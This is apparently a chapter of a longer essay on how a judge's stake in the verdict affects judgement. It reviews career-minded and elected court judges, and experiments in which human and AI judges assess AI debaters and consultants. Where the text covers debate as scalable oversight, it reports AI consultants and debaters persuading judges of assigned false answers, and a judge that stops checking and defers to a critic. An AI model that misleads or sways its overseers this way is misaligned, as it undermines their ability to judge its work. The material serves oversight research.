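Courtroom judges who hope for promotion face a similar pressure, but it can push them towards the unexpected verdict. Levy (2005), in *Careerist judges and the appeals process*, models a judge who cares only about appearing able to interpret the law correctly. She knows how other courts have decided similar cases but isn't bound by their decisions, and she forms her own view. More able judges form more accurate views, and each judge knows her own ability. If the losing party appeals, a higher court discovers the correct answer and affirms or reverses her decision.

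Suppose earlier decisions point to the correct answer 80% of the time, and judges' own accuracy is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Leaving aside the cost of appeals, a judge who disagrees with the earlier decisions should depart from them only if her own accuracy is above 80%. A judge with 70% accuracy should follow them even when she disagrees, because they still have a 63% chance of being right.

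If every judge behaved this way, observers would estimate, before any appeal, that judges who departed from earlier decisions were 89% accurate on average and that judges who followed them were 73% accurate. The judge with 70% accuracy would like the higher estimate. Under the threshold formula for a judge with a stake, she will depart from earlier decisions if the extra standing is worth at least a little more than a quarter of what a correct verdict is worth to her.

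Levy finds that careerist judges contradict earlier decisions more often than they should. Fear of reversal limits this. A party who loses despite favourable earlier decisions has a better chance on appeal, so departures from those decisions attract more appeals. The least able judges are the most likely to be wrong when they depart, so they have the most reason to fear reversal. They therefore cannot fully imitate the most able judges, and departing from earlier decisions is still some evidence of ability.

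Levy's judges and Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspapers both want to look competent, but the judges move away from the expected answer and the newspapers move towards it. In the newspaper example, poor sources report the unexpected answer more often than good ones do. In Levy's courts, able judges give it more often than less able ones, because they rely less on what others have decided. So to predict which way a judge will err, a debate designer needs to know not only that she cares about her reputation but also what observers infer from an unexpected verdict.

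Levy also compares two groups who might decide on promotions. Senior judges can easily work out the correct answer in every case, while outsiders learn it only when there is an appeal. Surprisingly, judges behave more efficiently when outsiders assess them. A judge assessed by outsiders can avoid some scrutiny by following earlier decisions, so the extra appeals that a departure attracts deter her. Senior judges would learn whether she was right even without an appeal. An earlier version of the paper, *Careerist judges* (2003), draws the same contrast between judges elected by the public and judges appointed by superior judges.

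### Sentencing before an election

Levy's outsiders want able judges and learn from appeals, but voters may pay attention to other things. Trial judges in 39 American states periodically stand for re-election, and in *Accountability and Coercion*, Huber and Gordon (2004) examine whether facing re-election affects how judges sentence. They assume that voters know little about what judges do, so one publicised case can decide a voter's opinion. They also assume that voters are more likely to notice a sentence that is too light than one that is too heavy.

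Suppose voters notice one in ten mistakenly light sentences and one in a hundred mistakenly heavy ones. A judge who cared only about avoiding noticed mistakes would give the heavy sentence whenever she saw more than a one-in-eleven chance that it was right. Most judges care about other things too, and Huber and Gordon's judges also want to impose the sentences they prefer. But they value keeping their office more as the election gets closer, so their sentences should become harsher.

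Huber and Gordon tested this on 22,095 criminal cases from Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Judges there keep their posts through referendums, and Huber and Gordon found that they became more punitive as their next referendum approached. They attribute between 1,818 and 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect, an average of about one to one and a half extra months per case.

Comparing sentences at different points in the electoral cycle is more informative than comparing electoral systems. Berdejó and Yuchtman (2012), who study sentencing in Washington State, discuss research from Kansas showing that judges in counties with partisan elections sentence differently from judges in counties with referendums. That research attributes the gap partly to differences in the judges' own preferences, but there is no obvious reason for a judge's preferences to change over the electoral cycle.

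Elections may also make some judges more lenient. Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, argue that a judge whose severe sentences have made her look strict becomes milder before an election, while a judge with a history of light sentences becomes more severe. They found evidence for this pattern in data from Pennsylvania. Elections could still make judges harsher on average if the lenient judges change more than the strict ones.

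These studies can't show which sentences were correct, because there is no ground truth to compare them with. The change in severity might even bring sentences closer to what the public considers just. But a burglary doesn't become more serious because an election is near, so at least some of the change probably reflects the judge's interest in keeping her post. The studies also concern punishment, where judges have wide discretion, so they are weaker evidence of how much an election would sway a judge on a question of fact.

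### When reputation rewards the truth

Defenders of reputation can reply that fear of exposure keeps many people honest. Shavell argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that the possibility of appeal improves decisions because it threatens adjudicators who stray too far from what society wants. An appeals process needn't cost much, because adjudicators who can foresee an appeal will decide in a way that prevents it. Levy's weaker judges show the same restraint. Similarly, the source in the table above does best to report B if the truth is likely enough to come out.

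That example also gives a condition for when reputation favours honesty. Let d be the chance that the truth comes out and p the source's own confidence that B is right. Let G be the reputation gained by proving right instead of wrong, and C the reputation gained by reporting the expected answer when nobody ever finds out. Reporting B then earns the better reputation on average when

d(2p − 1)G > (1 − d)C.

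In the example, G is 67 points and C is 33. A source that is certain of B will report it honestly only if the chance of disclosure is at least about 33%, and one that is only 70% sure needs a chance of about 55%. Reputation therefore discourages honest but uncertain reports more than confident ones, so it can silence early warnings even where it deters outright lies. In Prendergast's firm, the chance of disclosure, d, is zero because nobody learns more than the boss and the employee already know.

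Even a high chance of disclosure is not enough if it reveals the wrong thing. Morris's policy maker always learns whether the programme helped, yet an adviser who was right to report harm still loses standing, because the policy maker wants to know whether she is biased and can learn little about that from the outcome. He would learn more from proof of the evidence she had when she gave her advice. Pennsylvania's voters learn about some mistakes, but if they hear mainly about light sentences, more coverage of the same kind would push judges further towards heavy ones.

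Concern for reputation encourages honesty only if an honest report earns a better reputation on average than the convenient one, given everything observers are likely to find out. Some questions meet this condition more easily than others. Users may discover within weeks whether a program contains a bug, and a judge who expects this has good reason to rule as she believes. But no later event will settle whether a historical figure acted justly, so observers can assess the judge only by whether they like her answer.

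## Experiments with judges who have no stake in the verdict

In most experiments on AI debate, neither money, comfort nor reputation gives the judges a reason to prefer one answer. The judges are strangers recruited online, or AI models, and they gain nothing from a wrong verdict. These are probably the easiest conditions under which debate will ever have to work.

### Stories the judge has no time to read

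Two early experiments found no benefit from debate. For the first, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired experienced writers to read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. For each question about a story, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Each argument could be up to 500 characters and came with one to three short passages copied from the story. Judges then had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. They earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents if they were right.

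The judges saw some questions with the story alone, some with the copied passages added, and some with both the passages and the arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the passages but no arguments. Judges could verify each passage with one click, which showed where it came from. A quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey mistrusted the arguments, which were in the writers' own words.

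The two writers in that experiment never answered each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. Judges who saw only the story and the passages answered 74.8% of questions correctly. Judges who also saw the arguments got 72.8% right after the opening round and 72.2% after the rebuttals. The drop was small enough to be chance, but there was no sign that the arguments helped.

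In later experiments on the same kind of question, the judge couldn't see the story. The debaters could quote from it, and the judge could rely on the quotations being genuine. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues rewarded their judges for accuracy and found that the judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When Khan, Hughes and colleagues used AI debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question. AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% when they saw only the question.

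Parrish's judges could skim the story themselves. In the later experiments the story was hidden, so judges could learn what it contained only from the debate, much like the network that saw only the pixels the debaters chose to reveal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from finding the relevant evidence, so debate should help less when a supervisor already has all the documents.

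Judges may benefit more from reading both sides of a question than from seeing the debaters respond to each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the debaters had practised against copies of themselves. The judge was right on 82.5% of easy questions after a debate and 82.2% after reading two opposing cases prepared separately. Debate had a larger lead on hard questions, 65.7% to 62.0%.

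### When the judge can see everything

A person supervising a more capable system may have every document and still not understand the work. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to this by giving AI judges problems in mathematics, coding and logic with nothing hidden. Debate did better than consultancy, but by less than in the experiments with hidden stories. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate offered little improvement over direct judging. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

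*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines when debate does help such a judge. One AI model solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model, which sees the whole problem and the whole solution, then judges whether the solution is correct. The problems are 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples.

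The critic has no assigned position and can agree with the solution. Both speakers can win. The consultancy used for comparison is fairer than usual because the consultant defends its own answer instead of one chosen for it.

The experimenters scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot do well by accepting every solution. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

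| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's lead over consultancy | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
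| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The size of the gain depends partly on the wording of the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the lead in the first row fell to 7.3 points, which was still too large to attribute to chance.

In the three pairs where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct ones they rejected hardly changed. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is the more useful improvement if the verdicts serve as training rewards, because accepting a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

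In those three pairs the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and in the other two it was about equally good. The debater was better at solving the problems in all five pairs, so that advantage alone was not enough. This is close to common sense, because an adviser who is no better than you at spotting mistakes has little to teach you about them. But it means a designer can check whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting mistakes before relying on a debate, at least on problems with known answers.

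The judge also has to check the critic's objection instead of taking it on trust, but adding a critic can evidently make a judge check less. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy. When a critic was added, that fell to 31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the two speakers had claimed.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the results cannot show whether either condition alone would have been enough. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, which could explain their success more simply.

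Where debate had helped, judges gave the same verdict at least 94% of the time when every speech after the critic's first was removed. Judges who heard a critic were also about as accurate as the critic, to within three points. Both findings are probably due in part to the critic's freedom to agree, which makes an objection alone a warning sign. In a debate with assigned answers, the opponent always objects, so the judge can learn only from its reasons. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for asking for a sincere second opinion than for assigning debaters opposing answers.

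### Sceptics and believers on COVID-19

The judges in those experiments rarely had opinions about the question beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people do have opinions, COVID-19. They surveyed 650 Americans about it and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

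The researchers chose 121 claims that experts had already checked against scientific articles. For each claim, one copy of the AI model GPT-4o argued that it was true and another argued that it was false. Both could cite web pages, some reliable and some containing misinformation, but the judge could not open them. Each debate lasted three rounds, and the judge could question either side. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after the debate.

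After a debate, the accuracy of mainstream judges rose from 64.2% to 71.1%, and that of sceptics rose from 62.0% to 69.0%. After consultancy, mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%, while sceptics' accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3%.

The paper's abstract gives debate's advantage over consultancy in final accuracy as 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The advantage is three times as large for mainstream judges because consultants badly misled them. The 4.7-point gap for sceptics could also be due to chance (p = 0.2).

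Sceptics learned as much as anyone else, which is encouraging. But the two groups started out almost equally accurate, so a person's general view of the pandemic had little to do with whether they got a particular claim right. One claim was that talking releases droplets that can hang in the air for minutes, and another was that flight had led bats to evolve protection against viruses. Someone who distrusts vaccines can be right about bats without changing their mind about vaccines. The experiment shows that sceptics can learn from a debate, but it doesn't show that debate can overcome scepticism.

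Debate was less likely to correct judges who were more confident in their mistakes. Rahman and colleagues grouped the judges by their initial confidence. Among those who began wrong, debate corrected 61.5% of the least confident, 50.0% of the middle group and 33.3% of the most confident. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the most confident, but the difference from debate was not significant. The results give no evidence that an opponent helped correct confidently held mistakes.

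Some of debate's overall ten-point lead over consultancy could have arisen because the debate judges had more practice and were selected for how well they had judged earlier. All 68 judges first took part in consultancies, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

### Judges who start from a false belief

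Carro and colleagues designed their questions so that a judge's beliefs would directly affect the judge's answer. For each of ten little-known developments in science and technology, they wrote one true and one false general statement, then ten pairs of specific statements that followed from the general ones. One false general statement was that nobody had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. A judge might then have to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research into them. Anyone who thinks that such aircraft never existed will naturally choose the second.

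The debaters were two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Neither had private documents or knew what the judge believed. Five experiments used a total of 507 human judges, some of whom sat on panels. In the main test of debate, 92 people each read one debate. Pay averaged about £17 an hour for the debates and £11 for the consultancies, and Carro and colleagues report no payment for correct verdicts.

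The rise reported earlier, from 41.3% to 57.6%, combines two groups. Those who started with the true general belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Those who started with the false one went from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them were still wrong after the debate. The second group's gain is large, but with only 45 people it was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

The final accuracy of 57.6% is less impressive than the gain. Of the 92 judges, 53 chose correctly, and 92 coin tosses would come up heads at least that often about 9% of the time. The judges also began below 50%, so accuracy would have risen towards 50% even if the debates had only confused them into guessing.

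The direction of the changes is better evidence. Judges who were guessing would abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones. After debate, 19 of the 54 judges who began wrong switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who began right switched to the wrong one. The changes after consultancy did look like guessing, since 16 of the 39 judges who began wrong switched to the right answer and 18 of the 41 who began right switched to the wrong one.

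The table breaks down both studies with human judges in this way, giving the changes as a percentage of all verdicts. Some of the figures for Rahman and colleagues were calculated from the totals they report.

| Judges | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 15.5% | 8.6% |
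| | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 19.9% | 14.9% |
| Carro and colleagues, all | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Debate and consultancy corrected judges' mistakes at about the same rate, within a couple of points, even though the consultant was right only half the time. Debate did better because fewer judges who were already right switched to a wrong answer after hearing both sides.

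The figures for the COVID-19 consultancies suggest why. When a consultant contradicted a judge's initial answer, the judge switched 74.7% of the time if that answer was wrong and 50.7% of the time if it was right. True answers were easier to defend even without an opponent, but consultants defending false ones still persuaded judges who had been right more than half the time, whereas in a debate an opponent would have answered their arguments.

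Debate would still help judges who started at chance. If they began at 50% accuracy and changed their minds at the rates Carro and colleagues observed, debate would raise their accuracy to about 62%, while consultancy would leave it at about 49%. These estimates are rough because the rates come from small numbers, but they account for the unequal starting points noted earlier.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges who change their answer change the belief behind it. They had another 89 people read a debate and then asked them about a second point on the same topic. Someone who had read about the ban on supersonic flights, for example, might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first point before the debate and 58.4% on the second point after it. The final score was about the same as for judges asked about the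 debated point, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the correction carries over. But that score was not significantly better than chance, and the difference between the two groups is uncertain by more than 13 points either way, so it remains unclear whether the correction carries over.

Judges' confidence can help a supervisor somewhat in deciding which verdicts to use. Including the judges who later sat on panels, 61.3% of human judges were right after reading a debate. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74.0% were right. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left just over a quarter of the verdicts. After a consultancy, judges' average confidence had risen from 57 to 73, but their accuracy had not risen.

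The COVID-19 judges show the same contrast on the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from worse than that baseline (0.272) to slightly better (0.231), while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

### AI judges with and without assigned beliefs

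AI judges did not improve as consistently. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI models. With no belief assigned, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 slipped, but any of these changes could be due to chance. Three small open models got worse, most clearly Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing.

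The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, which left few mistakes for a debate to correct. The smaller models had more to gain, but may have been too weak to follow the arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debater is neither very small nor very large. Their human judges don't fit this explanation neatly, since they were presumably furthest behind the debaters and still benefited. The experiment also did not vary the gap directly.

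Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general belief about each topic, using the false beliefs to imitate mistaken people. The table shows the results for models instructed to hold the false belief.

| Judge told to hold a false belief | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
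| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Debate corrected Gemini 2.5 Pro about one time in six and made two other models less accurate. Among the Claude judges, those told to hold the true belief became slightly more accurate, rising from 91.4% to 93.4%. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering their accuracy from 92% to 75% and raising that of judges told to hold the false belief from 11% to 21%. The Claude judges tended to defer to a single adviser, but when two advisers disagreed, they relied on the belief they had been given.

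These judges are poor stand-ins for mistaken people. Without the instruction, the same models gave the right answer at least 84% of the time, and they still had that knowledge when they followed the instruction and gave the wrong answer. In that respect they are more like a judge with a stake than one who lacks a fact, because something other than the evidence favoured one verdict. They were also instructed to revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have treated the two requests as conflicting, so some results may reflect which request a model prioritised.

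Rahman and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about AI judges. They gave GPT-4o personas based on the human participants, using each person's age, politics, religion and other details, along with their answers to thirteen questions about COVID-19. After a debate, the judges with personas were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew whom they were addressing, and 77.3% when they did not. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, about the same as the human judges' 70.1%. Debate beat consultancy for every kind of AI judge. It is unclear why a persona would make the model more accurate.

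Differences in design help explain the disagreement. The COVID-19 debaters could read web pages that the judge could not see, so the judge could learn something new from a debate. The debaters in the later study relied on what they had learned in training, and the judges had probably learned much of it too.

The assigned beliefs also differed in how directly they bore on the claims being judged. An imitation sceptic's opinion of vaccines seldom settles a claim about droplets or bats, but a model told that no aircraft can reliably fly faster than sound would almost have to abandon that instruction to accept that a government banned supersonic passenger flights. Carro and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the beliefs in their experiment may have overridden more of the models' prior knowledge.

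The studies also emphasise different comparisons. Rahman and colleagues mainly compare AI judges after a debate with AI judges after a consultancy, while Carro and colleagues compare the same judge before and after. Claude Sonnet 4 with no assigned belief got worse under both formats, ending at 79.0% after debate and 76.6% after consultancy. Debate therefore looks slightly better than consultancy, but harmful compared with the judge's starting point.

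The choice of judge explains less, because both studies used GPT-4o. When Carro and colleagues assigned it beliefs, half of them true and half false, its accuracy rose significantly, from 53.8% to 60.9%. The two studies roughly agree on GPT-4o, the only judge they share.

### What judges stood to gain

None of these experiments varied what a judge would gain from a wrong verdict. The human judges earned something extra for being right, or were paid for their time whatever they decided. The AI judges received no reward. Some of the COVID-19 sceptics may have found their views comforting, which would give them a stake, but nobody measured this, and for most of the claims that comfort can't have been great.

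Parrish and colleagues came closest to a test when they changed how they paid judges. Judges could decline to answer, and the payments at first made this worthwhile unless a judge was at least 60% sure. The researchers later raised that threshold to 75%.

| Condition | Pay rule | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | Answer if 60% sure | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| No arguments | Answer if 75% sure | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
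| Opening arguments | Answer if 60% sure | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Opening arguments | Answer if 75% sure | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |

Under the stricter rule, judges declined to answer about three times as often and made fewer mistakes, but the answers they gave were not significantly more accurate. The money changed whether judges answered and had little visible effect on what they believed. A stake works the same way in the threshold model, except that it favours one answer, whereas the stricter rule made both equally risky.

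The judges' reported confidence suggests that a small stake could undo the gains. In the main test by Carro and colleagues, judges reported an average confidence of 68 out of 100 after reading a debate. If that is a fair estimate of the chance of being right, a judge who favours B thinks A has a 32% chance of being correct. She will rule for A once her stake in that verdict reaches 36% of what a correct verdict is worth to her. Parrish and colleagues paid 40 cents for a correct answer, and at that rate the stake would need to be about 15 cents, or 28 cents for a judge who is 85% sure.

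Real people might demand a larger payment, because many dislike giving a verdict they think is false. They might also accept a smaller one, if being paid made them read one side's arguments more kindly. In the first case, the debate would still lead them to the right belief, but the payment would give them a reason to ignore it. In the second, they may never reach the right belief. We can't tell these cases apart from the existing experiments, because none of the judges had a reason to misreport their beliefs or favor one side.

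A direct test would not cost much, because researchers already have hundreds of debates with known answers. They could pay every judge for accuracy and offer a randomly chosen half a further bonus for ruling one way. They could also pay all the judges separately for an honest estimate of which side is right. If the bonus changed the verdicts but not the estimates, the debate would have informed judges who then ruled against what they had learned. If it changed both, the stake would have affected how they heard the argument. Until someone runs such a test, the gains of seven and sixteen points apply only to judges with no stake in the verdict.

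## Public debates before audiences with a stake in the answer

Nobody has yet paid the judges of an AI debate to prefer one side, but many people outside the laboratory already have a preference. A competitive debater wants her side to have the stronger case, and a voter may enjoy believing that her party deserves to win. Studies of debating tournaments and elections therefore come closer to testing people with a stake in the answer than the experiments with COVID-19 sceptics did.

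People with a stake in the answer can respond to a debate in several ways that are easy to confuse. A voter may learn facts, such as what a candidate has promised to spend. She may change her mind about which side to support. Or she may reach the right answer, which researchers can check only when they know what it is. One response can occur without the others, as when a voter learns both candidates' tax plans but votes as she always has, or changes her vote because one candidate was funnier.

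### What a swing in the audience measures

In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series, debated the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. In audience votes, support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% after it. The series awards victory to the side that gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them.

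If the same people voted both times, a three-point swing could mean that anywhere from 3% to 69% of them switched sides, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. The swing could also happen without either side having the better arguments. If the debate merely confused people and 9% of each camp switched at random, the motion would lose about six points and gain about three, because more people supported it to begin with. That would leave it with the 64% that the organisers reported.

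The scoring rule also gives supporters a reason to vote insincerely. Someone who favours the motion can help her side by voting against it at the start and for it at the end. Even if every vote was sincere and every switch was a response to an argument, the result would show only that the audience moved three points away from Bengio's view. To tell whether it moved towards the truth, we would need to know whether AI is an existential threat, which is the question the speakers were debating.

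### Debaters who come to believe their side

People who have to argue for a position tend to persuade themselves of it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele tested this in *Self-Persuasion* (2021) with 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two of them online. The organisers announce a motion, such as one regretting the EU's introduction of freedom of movement, and assign the sides at random. Debaters get 15 minutes to prepare and then debate for about an hour. Because the assignment is random, a consistent difference in belief between debaters on opposing sides must come from the side they were assigned.

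The researchers asked debaters to estimate the probability of various factual statements, each of which would help one side if true. One was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. More accurate estimates improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize. At the start of the tournament, the two sides' beliefs matched. After 15 minutes of preparation, proposition debaters rated the statements that helped them about seven percentage points more likely than their opponents did.

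The table shows this gap before and after the debate. It also shows the gap between debaters whose politics matched the proposition and those whose politics didn't, whichever side they had to argue.

| Gap in factual beliefs between | After preparing | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters assigned to opposite sides | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Debaters with different politics | 4.6 points | 1.4 points |

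The debate did not clearly undo the self-persuasion. The gap between the sides fell by about two points, with a margin of error of about four points either way, so a debate could plausibly close most of the gap or widen it slightly. The debaters did learn their opponents' arguments, but most of the difference in belief remained. At the online tournaments, the number of arguments they could think of for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. When Schwardmann and colleagues asked again on the second day of those tournaments, the gap was still about 80% as large as it had been after the debates.

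Political disagreement fell further. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest this is because the contest often makes debaters argue against their own politics, while it keeps rewarding them for defending their assigned side. That would be encouraging for debate, since a listener's loyalties resemble political leanings more than assigned roles. But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Judging by the standard errors in the paper, the drop of 3.2 points could be due to chance, and it isn't much larger than the drop in the first row.

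A smaller gap would not have meant better answers, either. The adjudicators of the online debates, who had no side to defend, answered the same questions before the debates and earned an average 69.3% chance of winning the prize. Debaters earned about 65.5%, so having a side made them less accurate. But both groups would have done better by answering "50%" to every question, which would have earned them a 75% chance under the scoring rule.

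More experienced debaters were less biased about facts. The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among debaters with more than the median number of years in debating and 10 points among the rest. But both groups favoured their own side by about 6 points when they estimated how often it would win in other rooms. Adjudicators expected the bias in factual beliefs and overestimated it at the online tournaments, where they predicted a gap of 10.5 points and the actual gap was 7.8.

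These effects are only about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. Most judges never have to make a speech, so the finding applies more directly to a judge who has already taken a side in public or will have to defend her verdict to a superior. She may start to believe her case while preparing it.

### Televised debates that moved almost nobody

Voters can hear both candidates without having to argue for either. *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?* (Le Pennec and Pons, 2022) uses surveys in which a new group of people was interviewed each day before an election and again after it. If a debate leads people to settle on a candidate, those who stated their voting intention just after it should be more likely to vote that way than those who stated it just before.

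This method can detect changes that an ordinary poll would miss. Suppose a debate moves 5% of voters from candidate A to candidate B and another 5% from B to A. Each candidate's share in the polls would stay the same. But voters who switched and had stated their intention before the debate would later report a different vote, while those who stated it afterwards would not. Voters also tend to settle on a choice as an election approaches, with or without debates. Le Pennec and Pons could allow for this because some debates took place closer to election day than others.

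A study of 56 televised debates in 31 elections and seven countries found that they had no significant effect on votes. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a rise of more than half a percentage point in the share of people who voted as they had said they would. The result was the same among people who reported watching the debates, among those most likely to decide late, for the first debate of a campaign, and for debates in close races.

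Fixed loyalties cannot fully explain this, because between 17% and 29% of voters in the full set of 62 elections made up their minds during the last two months. Over those months, people's beliefs about the candidates changed, and so did the issues they considered most important, but their policy opinions stayed much the same. Many voters were open to persuasion, but the debates didn't persuade them. Le Pennec and Pons conclude that the news media and other citizens probably influence votes more than the candidates' own appeals do.

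Le Pennec and Pons also mention an experiment on the last American presidential debate of 2004, in which 145 people watched in a laboratory and rated the candidates immediately. Their ratings changed a lot, but the multi-country surveys show no effect on voting intentions one to three days after a debate, so Le Pennec and Pons suspect that such impressions fade quickly. Experiments on AI debate usually record the verdict as soon as the debate ends, so some of the changes they find might not last a week.

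The study measures only whether people changed their minds, not whether viewers learned anything or voted for the better candidate.

### A road show in Sierra Leone

Bidwell, Casey and Glennerster (2018), in *Debates*, found that debates affected both voters' knowledge and their votes. Before Sierra Leone's 2012 parliamentary elections, a media organisation filmed debates between the candidates in 14 constituencies. During the five weeks before the vote, a travelling cinema showed the films to large public gatherings. The researchers randomly chose which of 224 polling centres would get a screening, then used exit polls and official results to compare centres with and without one. In centres with a screening, 82% of respondents had attended one, compared with 4% elsewhere.

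| Outcome | No screening | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Knew roughly how much public money an MP controls | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Knew the first spending priority of one main party's candidate | 14% | 29% |
| Chose a candidate who shared their own first priority | 42.5% | 51.5% |
| Voted for the candidate whom experts thought had won the debate | 62% | 65.5% |

In the first two rows, people learned facts and still remembered them up to five weeks later. The third could mean that voters found candidates who agreed with them, or that they adopted the opinions of candidates they already liked. Bidwell and colleagues could not distinguish between the two because they had no record of what voters thought beforehand.

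The last row shows that some people changed their votes, but not that they chose the right candidate. A panel of 25 people from government and civil society decided who had won each debate, and a good debater may make a poor MP. The debate winner was usually already the local favourite. The closest candidate lost by 14 points, and Bidwell and colleagues calculate that the screenings could not have changed the result in any of the constituencies.

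Some of the gain may also have come from campaigning. Candidates visited more often and gave voters more gifts in places that had a screening, presumably because they noticed the crowds. To isolate the effect of the debate itself, Bidwell and colleagues showed it to other voters privately on a tablet. A second group heard an audio summary of the candidates' policies and qualifications, and a third watched a short clip of the candidates talking about their hobbies and families.

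The summary taught people about as much as the debate did, but it didn't change their votes. Only those who watched the full debate moved towards its winner, and the estimate is uncertain enough that even this shift could be chance. This is some evidence that people can learn the facts without changing their minds. It also counts slightly against the hope that debate works by conveying information, because any extra persuasive power the debate had must have come from something the summary left out. Bidwell and colleagues point to the candidates' personalities. Hearing two rivals answer the same question may also have helped.

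### Why the election studies disagree

The different ways of measuring votes can't explain the conflict. If the televised debates had permanently moved 3.5% of voters, the share of people voting as they had said they would should have risen by roughly that amount, which is seven times the largest effect Le Pennec and Pons consider compatible with their data.

Researchers suggest that voters in Sierra Leone responded more to debates because they had so little political information. Only one in four could name a single responsibility of an MP, fewer than 10% had a television, and nearly 70% of adults could not read. Suppose a voter rates each candidate out of ten by averaging everything she has heard about him. She rates her usual candidate 6.5 and his rival 6, and the rival then gives a debate performance she rates 9. If she had heard only two things about the rival before the debate, his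 rating rises to 7 and she now prefers him. If she had heard fifty, his rating rises only to 6.06 and she stays with her usual candidate, even if she listens just as carefully.

Informing voters who know little doesn't guarantee an effect, however. Bidwell and colleagues cite a coordinated set of information campaigns in six elections in developing countries, which had no overall effect on how people voted. They think debates may do better because debates cover many issues, show what the candidates are like and are harder for politicians to dismiss than an outside group's report card.

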